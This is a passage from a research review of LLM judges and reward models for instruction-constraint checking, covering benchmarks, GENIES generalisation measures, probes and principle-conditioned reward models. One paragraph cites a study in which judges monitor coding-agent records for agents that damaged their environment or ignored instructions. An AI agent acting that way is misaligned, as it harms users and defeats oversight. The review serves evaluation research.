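The IF-RewardBench judges gave all their verdicts on a response in a single pass, which takes fewer calls than judging each constraint separately but may lower accuracy. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods, with written reasoning in both. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on satisfied constraints and the accuracy on violated ones, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% with separate calls and 70.4% with a single pass, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 77.4% and 69.9%.

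Pan and colleagues' test design probably exaggerates this difference. Four language models first judged each response in a single pass, and the researchers discarded every constraint on which all four agreed, leaving cases that are difficult to judge in a single pass. The same four models then judged the remaining constraints one at a time. Their unanimous verdicts became the labels for 2,034 "easy" cases, so a judge using separate calls used the same method that produced those labels.

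The four still disagreed on 1,452 "hard" cases. The labels for these come from two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wherever those two agreed. On these cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-4o 56.0%, GPT-5.1 72.3%, Gemini-3-Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%. o3's score isn't independent evidence, since o3 helped to produce the labels. People who labelled a sample of 160 cases from the whole test agreed with 85% of the labels, so even a perfect judge might score only around 85%.

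More computation per verdict also helped on IF-RewardBench. Turning off GLM-4.6's reasoning mode lowered its τ_b from 0.422 to 0.284. A majority vote over five attempts raised it to 0.484, and more votes didn't raise it further. Voting raised Qwen-3-32B's τ_b only from 0.285 to 0.296.

### Ranking whole responses

A scalar reward model can't fill in a checklist, so Wen and colleagues tested dedicated reward models only on whole responses. The reward models' scores therefore aren't directly comparable with Gemini-3-Pro's 0.609, which came from the task with a checklist. On whole responses, Gemini-3-Flash reached a τ_b of 0.513, and the eight reward models ranged from 0.020 to 0.133. If there were no ties, 0.513 would mean ranking about 76% of pairs correctly and 0.133 about 57%.

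Even on this task, the test conditions differed. General models compared two responses under a prompt that told them to prioritise instruction-following, and an Elo rating system converted their choices into scores. Discriminative reward models such as Skywork-Reward-V2 scored each response on its own. Model size also affects the comparison. Skywork-Reward-V2 has 8 billion parameters but still outscored two general models about nine times larger, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct (0.048) and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (0.054). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model of the same size and family as Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 0.000. Preference training may therefore have given Skywork-Reward-V2 some ability to judge constraints, but far less than the best general models have.

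The eight reward models also don't include Ren and colleagues' constraint classifier or IF-CRITIC, both of which take a constraint or checklist as input. The figure of 0.133 is evidence only about reward models that assess a response as a whole.

Part of the weakness comes from 50 of the 247 instructions with a system prompt, in which the system prompt and the user ask for incompatible things, such as one sentence and at least two. Most models preferred the response that obeyed the user, although the system prompt should have taken priority. On these instructions, Skywork-Reward-V2's τ_b was −0.489 and DeepSeek-V3.2's was −0.474, both much worse than guessing. A model can choose the wrong constraint in this way even if it detects violations perfectly well. Excluding these instructions would raise Skywork-Reward-V2's average to roughly 0.18 and Gemini-3-Flash's to 0.54, so they don't explain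 the gap between the two models.

*Skill-RM* (June 2026) suggests that the judge's procedure matters as well as the model. It gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B a reusable evaluation procedure, with criteria to apply and checks it could run. The model's τ_b on whole responses rose from 0.411 to 0.524, slightly above Gemini-3-Flash. On system prompts, it still scored below Gemini-3-Flash, at 0.413 against 0.489.

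### What makes a violation hard to detect

Wen and colleagues broke down the checklist results by category of constraint. Judges did best on numerical and format constraints, which have fairly explicit standards. They did worst on style and "situation", such as answering in the role of a historical figure, where they also fell furthest behind people. Pan and colleagues likewise found that constraints on role and persona were difficult, with four judges scoring between 71% and 82%. Their results for format were less favourable, as three of the four judges did slightly worse on the structure of a response than on average.

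Judges also handled a single constraint, or several that apply at once, better than a chain of tasks with separate conditions or a choice between branches, such as "if the closure lasts more than three days, add a map reference; otherwise give a phone number". The judge must first work out which condition applies, and an error at that step can make a correct check irrelevant.

Ranking accuracy fell as instructions included more constraints, and in conversations of four or more turns. Judging AI agents is also difficult because the judge has to follow a long record of actions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (October 2026) tested three judges, including Gemini-3-Flash, on 200 labelled cases from coding agents. The judges agreed well with people on narrower questions, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment. They struggled to tell whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that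 depended on the combined effect of all its actions.

The strength of the generator may matter most for training. Wen and colleagues found that responses from stronger models were harder to rank, probably because they contain fewer violations and are more alike. This explanation fits the results on Peng's IFBench, where accuracy was lower on pairs with one violation than on pairs with three. A judge tested on a weak generator's mistakes may therefore become less accurate as training removes the obvious mistakes.

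### Choosing the best of eight

To test whether these scores predict how well judges choose responses, Wen and colleagues collected 300 new instructions from a chat platform. One of the same 16 models wrote eight responses to each, people labelled them, and 15 judges each chose a best response. The last column of the table below gives the average share of constraints that the chosen responses satisfied. All the figures are for judging whole responses. Guessing would score 0.50 on LLMBar and Peng's IFBench, 0.25 on Precise IF and 0 on IF-RewardBench.

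| Model | LLMBar, adversarial | Precise IF | Peng's IFBench | IF-RewardBench (τ_b) | Constraints met, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.802 | 0.513 | 0.854 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.853 | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.456 | 0.857 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.881 | 0.681 | 0.678 | 0.288 | 0.835 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 0.881 | 0.644 | 0.628 | 0.133 | 0.817 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.439 | 0.331 | 0.577 | 0.000 | 0.796 |

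Skywork-Reward-V2 is level with DeepSeek-V3.2 on LLMBar, but DeepSeek-V3.2 chose better responses when picking the best of eight. IF-RewardBench clearly separates the two. Across all 15 judges, IF-RewardBench scores matched the best-of-eight ranking more closely than scores on the older tests did, as measured by Somers' D, a rank correlation related to Kendall's tau. The comparison somewhat favoured IF-RewardBench, because the best-of-eight data came from the same 16 generators and labelling procedure as its own.

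Better judging brought modest gains. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rankings had no correlation with the true order, so its score of 0.796 is probably close to what a random choice would achieve. GPT-5-mini, the best at this task, scored 0.857, about six percentage points higher. One likely reason for the small gain is that sometimes none of the eight responses met every constraint.

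## Does training on some constraint types carry over to others?

Researchers can test this directly by training a reward model on some constraint types, such as keywords, formats and tones, and testing it on a type missing from the training data, such as word limits. An accuracy of 70% on word limits would be hard to interpret without comparisons. If the same model reached only 72% after training on word limits, the type would be hard for it, and nearly everything it could learn would have carried over from the other types. If the underlying language model could already pick the right response 70% of the time, the reward training would have added nothing. And if the test contained only upper limits, always choosing the shorter response could beat all of these models.

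Shortcuts that ignore the input can still score well. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict which of five ingredients the model would avoid in a dish. The model avoided garlic 19% of the time and heavy cream 94% of the time. A rule that ignored the dish and used only these overall rates scored 77.4%. The probes beat this rule for only two ingredients, soy sauce and sugar.

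Researchers would also have to decide how much to hold out. Wen and colleagues sort constraints into 7 main categories and 54 smaller ones for IF-RewardBench. Holding out one of the smaller categories may leave similar ones in the training data, such as sentence limits when the test is on word limits. Some constraints also belong to several types, so Lee and colleagues let the annotators for MCJudgeBench give a constraint more than one label. "Open with a formal greeting of at most five words" involves tone, position and length, so a training set that contained it would not exclude any of the three.

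No published study seems to have trained a reward model on some constraint types and tested it on others. Researchers have held out constraint types when training generators, as in *RECAST* (2025) and the work of Pyatkin and colleagues, but a generator can learn to follow a new constraint without any reward model having judged it. Ren and colleagues trained a generator partly on their constraint classifier's scores and tested it on benchmarks with different constraints. It gained 6.1 points on AgentIF, a benchmark of agent tasks, and 7.3 on MultiChallenge, which uses longer conversations. The classifier scored only responses to the training constraints, so these gains don't show how accurate it would be on the new ones. Dedicated reward models score poorly on IF-RewardBench, but nobody has sorted its constraints by whether each model's training data included them, so those scores don't settle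 the question either.

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from checking answers to questions. Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model to judge whether a response matches a reference answer, then used it to train generators on two datasets that were new to the reward model. These generators did better than those trained with a rule-based check. But the reward model was still comparing answers with references, which is closer to judging a familiar constraint in a new request than to judging a new type of constraint.

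### GENIES: training on one task and testing on another

The closest early experiment changed the task instead of the constraint. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 "distribution shifts", each pairing a source dataset for training a reward model with a target dataset for testing it. Their main reward model was a standard scalar one built on Meta's LLaMA-30B language model. They trained it on about 650 response pairs at a time using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

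Clymer and colleagues call most of the shifts "extreme" because the source and target look very different. Some change the skill involved, and others change the difficulty, language, setting or quality of the responses. The reward model did well on many of them. After training on Python programming tasks, it picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. After training on easy visual pattern puzzles, it reached 75% on much harder ones.

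On these figures alone, the model might seem to have learned a general ability to judge whether a response follows an instruction. To check, Clymer and colleagues compared three accuracies on each target dataset:

- S is the accuracy of the model trained on the source.
- T is the best accuracy they could reach by training on data of the target's own kind.
- Z is the accuracy of LLaMA without any reward training, when it simply picks the response with lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so this rule favours whichever response the model finds more predictable.

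They then defined two measures, elicitation (El) and differential elicitation (DE):

El = S / T

DE = (S − Z) / T

Suppose a reward model trained on keywords, formats and tones gets S = 0.70 on word limits, with T = 0.90 and Z = 0.65. Elicitation is 0.70 / 0.90, or 0.78, which overstates the transfer because nearly all of that accuracy was available before training. Differential elicitation is only (0.70 − 0.65) / 0.90, or 0.06. With 200 test pairs, even the five-point gap between S and Z could easily be chance.

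T is only an approximate ceiling. It should measure what the model could already do, but training on the target may teach the model something new. A smaller LLaMA model reached 99% on hard logic puzzles after training on them, and Clymer and colleagues suspect it had learned a method specific to that task.

For US history, T was about 0.97, since an accuracy of 84% corresponds to an elicitation of 87%. The results for another shift with the same target imply that Z was about 0.66, so training on Python helped, with a differential elicitation of around 0.18. Training on visual puzzles helped much less, raising accuracy on the same history questions to only about 71%. How much carries over can therefore depend heavily on the training data, and a single source and target would be a poor basis for a general conclusion.

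Across all the extreme shifts, differential elicitation with LoRA averaged 0.07. If T is close to 1, as it was for most shifts, accuracy rose from roughly 74% to 81%. Most of the apparent generalisation occurred because good answers are usually more predictable than bad ones.

### Tests designed to expose shortcuts

The remaining shifts, which Clymer and colleagues call "probing", test for particular mistakes. In some, the right response would be less likely in ordinary internet text. One simplified example asks for an animal that barks, forbids answering in capitals, and mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. The ban on capitals is an ordinary format constraint, and it still applies despite the offer of money.

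The table shows the results when Clymer and colleagues combined sources from the extreme shifts with targets of this kind. The last two columns are calculated using the formulas above.

| Trained on | Tested on | S | Z | T | El | DE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Obeying despite an offered reward | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.50 | −0.03 |
| Python | Giving a wrong answer when asked to | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
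| US history | Being unhelpful when asked to | 0.12 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Visual puzzles | Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 0.13 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Visual puzzles | Resisting one form of sycophancy | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

The second and third rows bear most directly on constraints, because the user asks for something that would normally make a response worse. A model that judged adherence to the request would prefer the wrong or unhelpful answer. After training on history, the reward model instead preferred the helpful answer 88% of the time. For the harbour notice, a similar model might do well on a new constraint such as "be clear", which most good notices meet. It might do badly on "don't give a reason for the closure", which makes the notice less informative, and an average over both kinds of constraint would hide the difference.

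The reward model often favoured predictable text, even though its scoring layer started out random and so had no built-in preference for low perplexity. Across the 69 shifts, its accuracy rose and fell with that of the untrained perplexity rule (r = 0.7). It picked the same response as the rule in 70% of cases, but the correct response in only 66%.

One explanation is that low perplexity worked as a shortcut in training, since the preferred responses were usually the more predictable ones. Clymer and colleagues tested this and found little support. If it were right, reward models trained on datasets where the perplexity rule worked better should have shared more of its mistakes, but the correlation was only 0.2. Training on datasets where the rule usually failed should have taught the models to prefer surprising text, so that their accuracy fell where the rule's rose. Instead, the link between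 the two accuracies disappeared without reversing. The researchers suggest, on what they describe as weak evidence, that the models picked up features common in internet text, such as a helpful and agreeable manner, and that these features happen to correlate with low perplexity.

Increasing model size from 3 to 30 billion parameters improved accuracy on the extreme shifts but not, on average, on the probing ones. The larger reward models also made more of the same mistakes as the perplexity rule.

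### The 15 hardest shifts

Clymer and colleagues built a benchmark, also called GENIES, from 15 shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning generalised poorly, and tried several other training methods on it. The best was Mass Mean Shift, which averages the model's activations for good responses and for bad ones and takes the difference as a direction. It then picks the response that lies further along that direction. Because the method doesn't adjust the model's weights, it might be less likely to learn new shortcuts.

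Its differential elicitation averaged 12%, compared with 4% for LoRA and a ceiling of about 48%, but its accuracy was close to random or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts. The comparison is also slightly tilted in its favour, because Clymer and colleagues chose these shifts after standard fine-tuning did badly on them. Across all the extreme shifts, both methods scored 0.07. LoRA was more accurate when the training and test data were of the same kind, at 94% against 86%, so accuracy on familiar data was a poor guide to which method would generalise.

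One of the 15 shifts closely resembles a problem with length constraints. The preferred response was always the shorter one in the source data and always the longer one in the target data. The published figures imply that the LoRA model's accuracy on the target was almost 0%, while Mass Mean Shift's was about 60%. In other shifts, adding a few target examples to the training data often corrected the mistake. For one kind of sycophancy, 6 examples out of 650 were enough to raise accuracy sharply. But the preference for short responses persisted even when the longer response was preferred in 10% of the training pairs. Clymer and colleagues think the model may have memorised those exceptions instead of unlearning the preference.

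GENIES is indirect evidence about constraints. Its shifts mostly change the subject or the task, and almost all of its bad responses fail the request badly, whereas a response such as notice B fails by one word. LLaMA-30B is also very old, and there seems to be no replication on models from 2025 or 2026. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026), a related paper, compared ten reward models and ranked them differently from fixed benchmarks, but it did not separate constraint types.

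*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), which is closer to the Mass Mean Shift experiment, examines directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones. As in GENIES, success on one new task did not guarantee success on another. A direction learned from one arithmetic task reached an AUC of 0.96 on factual questions, but a direction from a second arithmetic task transferred weakly. Instructing the model to assess truth improved transfer in some cases, but the directions still failed on harder tasks.

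### Do language models represent "constraint satisfied" in general?

Transfer between constraint types would be easier to explain if a language model's activations contained one general signal for "this response does what was asked". A reward model built on that model could learn to use the signal from a few constraint types and apply it to the rest. Earlier probing research reported a similar signal, an "instruction-following dimension" that predicted whether a model would comply. It carried over to unseen tasks, such as writing a CV, but not to unseen types of instruction, such as including or excluding keywords. The signal therefore seems to have been specific to the instruction types in the probe's training data.

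Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, looked for a general signal in three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. They criticise earlier work for using labels that covered only the added instruction, not the rest of the request. Their nine tasks include most of the constraints in the harbour example, such as word counts, required and forbidden words, and formal or informal style. For each task, they collected equal numbers of satisfying and violating responses, ran them through the model, and trained a probe on the activations to tell the two apart. The probe therefore judged existing responses, much as a reward model does.

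Rocchetti and Ferrara trained one specialist probe for each of nine tasks and a general probe on all nine together. Specialist accuracy in Llama, averaged over every layer, position and type of probe, ranged from 69% for topic to 82% for character counts and forbidden words. Across the nine tasks, the specialists averaged about 76% for Llama, 75% for Gemma and 71% for Qwen, compared with 72%, 68% and 63% for the general probe. They take this as evidence against a universal signal, although the gap of four to eight points is modest and the general probe beat the weakest specialists.

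The general probe was trained on all nine tasks, so its results don't measure transfer to new ones. To test this, Rocchetti and Ferrara applied each specialist probe to the other eight tasks. Transfer was mostly weak, with exceptions, some of them unexpected. Llama's topic probe reached 78% to 87% on sentiment and on forbidden words. However, training on a single constraint type is a harsh test. A probe trained on eight types and tested on the ninth would better match a reward model, which would normally learn from many types.

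They also removed the information that one probe used from the activations, and measured how much worse the other probes performed. Most specialist probes performed almost as well without the information that the general probe used.

Some of the specialists may not have been detecting constraint satisfaction either. Rocchetti and Ferrara measured how strongly the directions used by their probes appeared when the models generated text without constraints. In Llama the signal was mostly weak, as it should be if it concerns constraints. In Qwen it was often stronger without a constraint than with one, which suggests that those probes relied on general features of language. Llama, the largest of the three models, also had the general probe that did best across tasks. Rocchetti and Ferrara doubt that a much larger model would have a more general signal. They think larger models organise their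 separate skills better and do not develop a single skill for constraints.

### Three causes of failure

A reward model can fail on a new constraint type for at least three reasons. Suppose its training included only upper limits on length, and the port authority now asks for at least 80 words. Notice A has 33 words and notice D has 95, and both are formal and use "harbour" twice, so D should win. If the reward model prefers A, it may have misread "at least" as "at most". It may be unable to count words reliably. Or it may have relied on a correlate, having learned from upper limits that shorter is better.

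An inability to count is a less likely explanation here, with 33 words against 95, than it would be with 78 against 82, but it does affect real verifiers. Wen and colleagues report that an earlier version of IF-CRITIC did well on other constraints that code can check but struggled with length. Trouble counting is a more plausible cause than trouble understanding the constraint, because the verifier received every constraint as text and a word limit is no harder to understand than a required layout. Performance improved when they corrected the training data with Python measurements, which supports this explanation.

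Reliance on a correlate is harder to detect, because it can still produce high scores. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested how well reward models chose the best of 16 solutions to mathematics problems, then repeated the test with part of the question cut off. In one setting, the average score fell by only 0.4 points, to 66.1, so the reward models could evidently rank the solutions without much help from the question. This may be tolerable in mathematics, where a sound argument often looks sound on its own, but it is not tolerable when judging constraints, because nothing in notices A and D shows which length the user wanted.

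Deleting the constraint is therefore a useful control. If a reward model still prefers A by the same margin after the length constraint is removed from the request, the constraint had no influence on the choice. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) applies this kind of control to generators, comparing prompts that imply a constraint with rewritten versions that don't. Llama 4 Scout answered correctly 80.8% of the time with the constraint and 51.9% without it, which suggests that it often gave the constrained answer whether or not the constraint was present. Qwen3-14B scored almost the same on both, at 77.7% and 77.8%. A test that used only the prompts with the constraint would have ranked Llama 4 Scout higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 90.9% to 77.6%, so newer and stronger models need the control too.

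Researchers can also check for specific correlates. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives simple measures for several, including the number of characters, the number of paragraph breaks, the amount of bold text, and the share of a response's words that also appear in the request. The last could help identify a reward model that favours responses for repeating the constraint's words. If one of these measures predicts the reward model's choices on a held-out constraint type better than the correct labels do, the reward model is probably relying on that correlate.

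A model's activations can show whether it misread a constraint or failed to use it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B to tell whether a prompt's constraint was active or removed, then measured whether the probe's output correlated with the answer the model favoured. It concluded that the models know the constraint but do not use it. If a similar probe could distinguish "at least 80" from "at most 80" in a reward model whose scores did not reflect the difference, misreading would be an unlikely cause, and researchers could look for another.

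These checks predict different results for each cause:

| Change to the test | If the model misreads the constraint | If it can't count | If it prefers shorter responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain "at least 80 words" with an example | Accuracy rises | Little change | Little change |
| Add each notice's true word count to the input | Little change | Accuracy rises | Little change |
| Delete the length constraint | The preference for A weakens | Errors become no more consistent | A still wins |
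| Move the two lengths closer to 80 | Little change until they are hard to tell apart | Errors increase | Little change while A is clearly shorter |

The causes can occur together. A model that can't count well is more likely to rely on a correlate, so supplying the word count might improve its accuracy without removing its preference for short text.

In GENIES, models trained on the target type scored close to 1 (T) for most shifts, including many where models trained on the source type scored poorly (S). The same LLaMA model could separate good responses from bad ones once it had suitable training data, so most of those failures were probably not due to inability. The reversal from short to long responses suggests that the model learned something that only correlated with good responses in training. When the request asks for a wrong or unhelpful response, the published results don't show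 whether the model misread the request or ignored it. Repeating the test with that part of the request deleted would be a simple way to find out.

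## Does giving the reward model the constraint as text help with new ones?

A reward model that takes its criterion as separate text, as the constraint classifier f(o, c) does, could in principle judge adherence to any constraint a user can write down. If the port authority wants a notice "for people who have never owned a boat", it can add that phrase to the input without retraining the model. But the text doesn't give the model the skills needed to check a constraint, such as counting words accurately.

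### New principles from the same pool

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained a reward model of this kind from Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. RewardAnything receives a criterion, which they call a "principle", along with a prompt and a list of responses. It writes out its reasoning, scores each response from 1 to 5, and ranks them. Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles by hand in five categories: content, structure, tone, logic and style. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for a benchmark, RABench.

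Four large language models produced the training labels by scoring and ranking each set of responses. An algorithm then looked for the longest ordering that enough of the four agreed on. This gave about 4,000 examples, equivalent to 173,000 response pairs. The researchers used these to train the reward model with GRPO. The model writes several evaluations of the same responses, and each evaluation earns a reward that depends mostly on how well it matches the labels. Some mistakes lower the reward more than others. For example, if three notices have true scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two lowers it more than swapping the last two. Complete, well-formed output accounts for 15% of the reward.

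For RABench, the researchers used different prompts and had ten language models write responses meant to follow each principle. The same four models supplied the labels, and two people checked every ranking. The final set has 1,002 rankings, or 31,806 pairs.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model | 63.0% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B before reward training | 71.3% | 0.53 |
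| RewardAnything, trained and tested without principles | 67.4% | – |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 0.65 |

The third row is a version of the deletion control described earlier. Without the principle, accuracy fell by 14.5 points, so RewardAnything was using the text. But it still ranked two thirds of the pairs correctly without it, presumably because responses that follow a principle badly are often worse in other ways.

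The gain of 10.6 points over Qwen3-8B probably overstates what the model learned about principles. Without ties, Qwen3-8B's tau of 0.53 corresponds to an accuracy of 76.5%, but its accuracy was 71.3%. For most of the other models, the two measures agree. Qwen3-8B may have sometimes returned an incomplete ranking, which lowered its accuracy but not its tau. If so, better-formed output accounts for roughly four of the 10.6 points.

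The test principles are also not very new, because they come from the same people, pool and five categories as the training principles. The pool has 36 principles on tone, for example, so an even split would have put about 27 of them in training. Some test principles may be new types of constraint, in the sense used earlier, but none belongs to a new category. The four models that labelled the training data also labelled the test data, so RewardAnything could have gained accuracy by learning how those models tend to judge. GPT-4.1, which scored slightly higher than RewardAnything, is one of the four.

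### Rubrics without a criterion

Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (*R3*, 2025) used ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. R3's input includes a description of the task, the user's request, one or two responses, and a rubric that defines each possible score or verdict. They selected a varied sample of 20,000 examples from 45 public datasets containing over 4 million. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote an assessment of each, and the researchers kept the roughly 14,000 whose verdict matched the original label. A smaller version uses about 4,000 of these, after they removed any example that Qwen3-4B, a small model, judged correctly in all five attempts.

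Anugraha and colleagues argue that every test rubric is new to R3, because they prepared rubrics separately for each example. This means very little for most of the data, because about 78% of the 14,000 examples compare two responses, and the rubrics for these comparisons come from three templates. One template defines the verdict "Response 1" as "Response 1 is the preferred choice over Response 2," which contains no criterion. Any criterion has to come from the task description or the request. In one training example, the user insists that the whole response be in Chinese, but the task description asks only about factual accuracy, so the example gives R3 no practice in judging the language constraint.

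R3's best-known results are therefore poor evidence about new criteria. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 84.0% on RM-Bench, a test of response pairs, compared with 81.5% for the Qwen3-14B model it started from. Removing the rubric lowered the accuracy of a version trained with LoRA from 83.5% to 76.3%, but this doesn't necessarily show that the text matters. If the RM-Bench rubrics used the same templates, removing them took away no criterion. Accuracy also fell below that of Qwen3-14B without reward training, so removing the rubric probably disrupted the model in some other way.

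FeedbackBench is a better test because each of its 1,000 rubrics describes in words what a response must do to earn each score from 1 to 5, and none of the rubrics appears in the training data. R3's tau on it was 0.71 with 8 billion parameters and 0.72 with 14 billion, up from 0.67 for both starting models. The criteria still resemble those R3 was trained on, because FeedbackBench is the test portion of a collection that supplied about 9% of R3's training examples. Prometheus-7B-v2.0, an older model from the project that created the collection, reached 0.79 on FeedbackBench but only 55.0% on RM-Bench. Anugraha and colleagues suggest that it is fitted to FeedbackBench's style of rubric. If so, 0.79 roughly indicates what training on closely matching data can achieve.

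The two projects reached different conclusions about training methods. When Yu and colleagues replaced GRPO with fine-tuning on the same data, accuracy on RABench dropped to 62.3%, below that of the untrained model, and they concluded that fine-tuning encourages memorisation. Anugraha and colleagues found almost no difference on RM-Bench, where reinforcement learning scored 83.8% and fine-tuning 83.5%, although reinforcement learning used about fourteen times the computation. R3's fine-tuning data included long written reasoning, which may explain why fine-tuning worked better there, but RM-Bench also requires much less adaptation to new criteria than RABench does.

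### Rules from another domain

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It trained a classifier that takes a conversation and a policy, which is a list of rules for a company's chatbot, and decides whether the chatbot broke any of them. For instance, an airline might forbid its chatbot to offer refunds, a rule that no general safety classifier would cover.

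DynaGuard's training data began with about 500 handwritten rules, which language models expanded to 5,000. These were combined into 40,000 policies, and GPT-4o labelled each conversation one rule at a time. The test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations built from handwritten descriptions, and none of its rules appears in training. Its policies are also longer than the training policies, with a median of ten rules instead of four. DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 73.1 out of 100, compared with 60.7 for its base model, Qwen3-8B, and 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini. The safety classifier LlamaGuard3 scored 13.1, even though its makers intended it to accept custom categories. None of these scores is very high, since a classifier that always answered "violated" would score 66.7 if half of the conversations contained a violation.

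A smaller experiment with Qwen3-4B comes close to holding out a whole category. Hoover and colleagues trained one copy only on company rules, which include no safety categories, and another only on safety data. They tested both on DynaBench and on WildGuard, a safety benchmark. The table shows the GENIES measures S (trained on the other domain), Z (untrained) and T (trained on matching data) for their results, using F1 instead of accuracy.

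| Trained on | Tested on | S | Z | T | S / T | (S − Z) / T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company rules | Safety | 68.0 | 41.0 | 79.6 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Safety data | Company rules | 33.3 | 26.7 | 75.4 | 0.44 | 0.09 |

Training on company rules carried over well to safety, but the reverse hardly worked, probably because the company rules were more varied. A classifier trained on thousands of different rules can't do well unless it uses the policy text. When nearly every policy forbids some kind of harm, the classifier can learn to detect harm and ignore the text.

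There are two reasons to be cautious about this improvement. Qwen3-4B's earlier training probably included a good deal about harmful content, so safety may be an unusually easy domain to transfer to. F1 also depends on how often a classifier answers "violated". The starting score of 26.7 suggests that Qwen3-4B missed most violations, so some of the improvement may come from answering "violated" more often rather than from applying the rules more accurately.

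DynaGuard's F1 was only slightly higher when it wrote out its reasoning before the verdict (73.1) than when it gave the verdict immediately (72.5), whereas RewardAnything's accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.9% without reasoning. This may be because two thirds of DynaGuard's fine-tuning examples contained only a verdict, while RewardAnything was always trained with reasoning.

### Knowing the constraint and checking it

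These results don't show whether stating the criterion better would help with constraints that need exact checking. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a relevant experiment in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* before training their own reward model, DeepSeek-GRM. They used the IFEval part of PPE, whose labels come from code, and Chat Hard, a set of difficult conversational pairs from the first RewardBench.

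In one condition, the judge received no principles. In another, it wrote its own principles for each pair before scoring the responses. For a third, the researchers had GPT-4o write principles and score the responses four times, then kept only the principles that led to the correct verdict.

| Principles | GPT-4o, IFEval | Gemma-2-27B, IFEval | GPT-4o, Chat Hard | Gemma-2-27B, Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
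| None | 56.0% | 56.1% | 76.1% | 59.1% |
| Written by the judge | 55.6% | 55.8% | 75.9% | 64.0% |
| Filtered | 57.5% | 57.3% | 77.8% | 68.0% |

On the IFEval pairs, self-written principles made no real difference to accuracy, and filtered ones added less than two points. The filtering needs the correct answers, so it couldn't be used on new data, and it favours any principle that happened to precede a correct guess. Even with that advantage, the gain could be chance, since the margin of error on 2,560 pairs is about two points either way. On Chat Hard, the same procedure raised Gemma's accuracy by nearly nine points.

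The difference makes sense if principles mainly help a judge work out what matters. An IFEval request already states its constraint, so a principle telling the judge to check that a notice has at most 80 words adds nothing, and the judge still has to count them. In Chat Hard, a judge may favour a polished answer to the wrong question, and a principle can redirect it. The experiment doesn't completely separate working out what matters from checking it, because a filtered principle may still be vague or emphasise something irrelevant.

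DeepSeek-GRM's mistakes support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues examined ten wrong verdicts from each benchmark and found that the principles were correct in most cases. The model mainly erred in judging the responses, including when this required counting or matching patterns, though it sometimes also weighted the principles badly.

DeepSeek-GRM, which was trained through reinforcement learning to write its own principles, scored 59.8% on the IFEval pairs. A scalar reward model built from the same base model, with as much of the same data as its format allowed, scored 66.0%, so writing out the criteria gave no advantage on these constraints. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models detect hidden features of the responses. These features could include shortcuts, and deleting the constraints from the requests would help show whether they do.

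DeepSeek-GRM did better with more attempts and a way to choose among them. Adding up its scores from 32 attempts gave 61.0% accuracy, and using only the half that a second model judged most reliable raised this to 70.4%. This may mean that DeepSeek-GRM could often check a constraint correctly but not consistently. However, the second model also received the responses, so some of the gain may have come from its own judgement of them.

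DynaGuard's result on IFEval is more favourable. Hoover and colleagues had Ministral-8B answer the IFEval prompts and gave DynaGuard the constraints as its policy. Whenever DynaGuard flagged a violation, it output an explanation and Ministral-8B generated a new response. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 63.8%, while feedback from three safety classifiers produced no improvement. If no correct response became incorrect, the second attempt fixed about 15% of the failures.

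So DynaGuard can detect at least some violations of constraints written for an unrelated benchmark. But the comparison doesn't include feedback from the original Qwen3-8B or a second attempt with no explanation, and either might have repaired some failures. The results also aren't broken down by constraint type. Some IFEval constraints, such as the required postscript, need no counting, and the whole gain could have come from those.

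### Which constraints should benefit?

Even if it counts correctly, a reward model trained on broad principles might treat an exact limit as a request for brevity and keep rewarding cuts to a notice that already meets it. Under "at most 80 words", notices of 33 and 79 words are equally acceptable, and one of 81 words fails. A model applying "be concise" would instead prefer the 33-word notice to the 79-word one and score the 79-word and 81-word notices almost the same.

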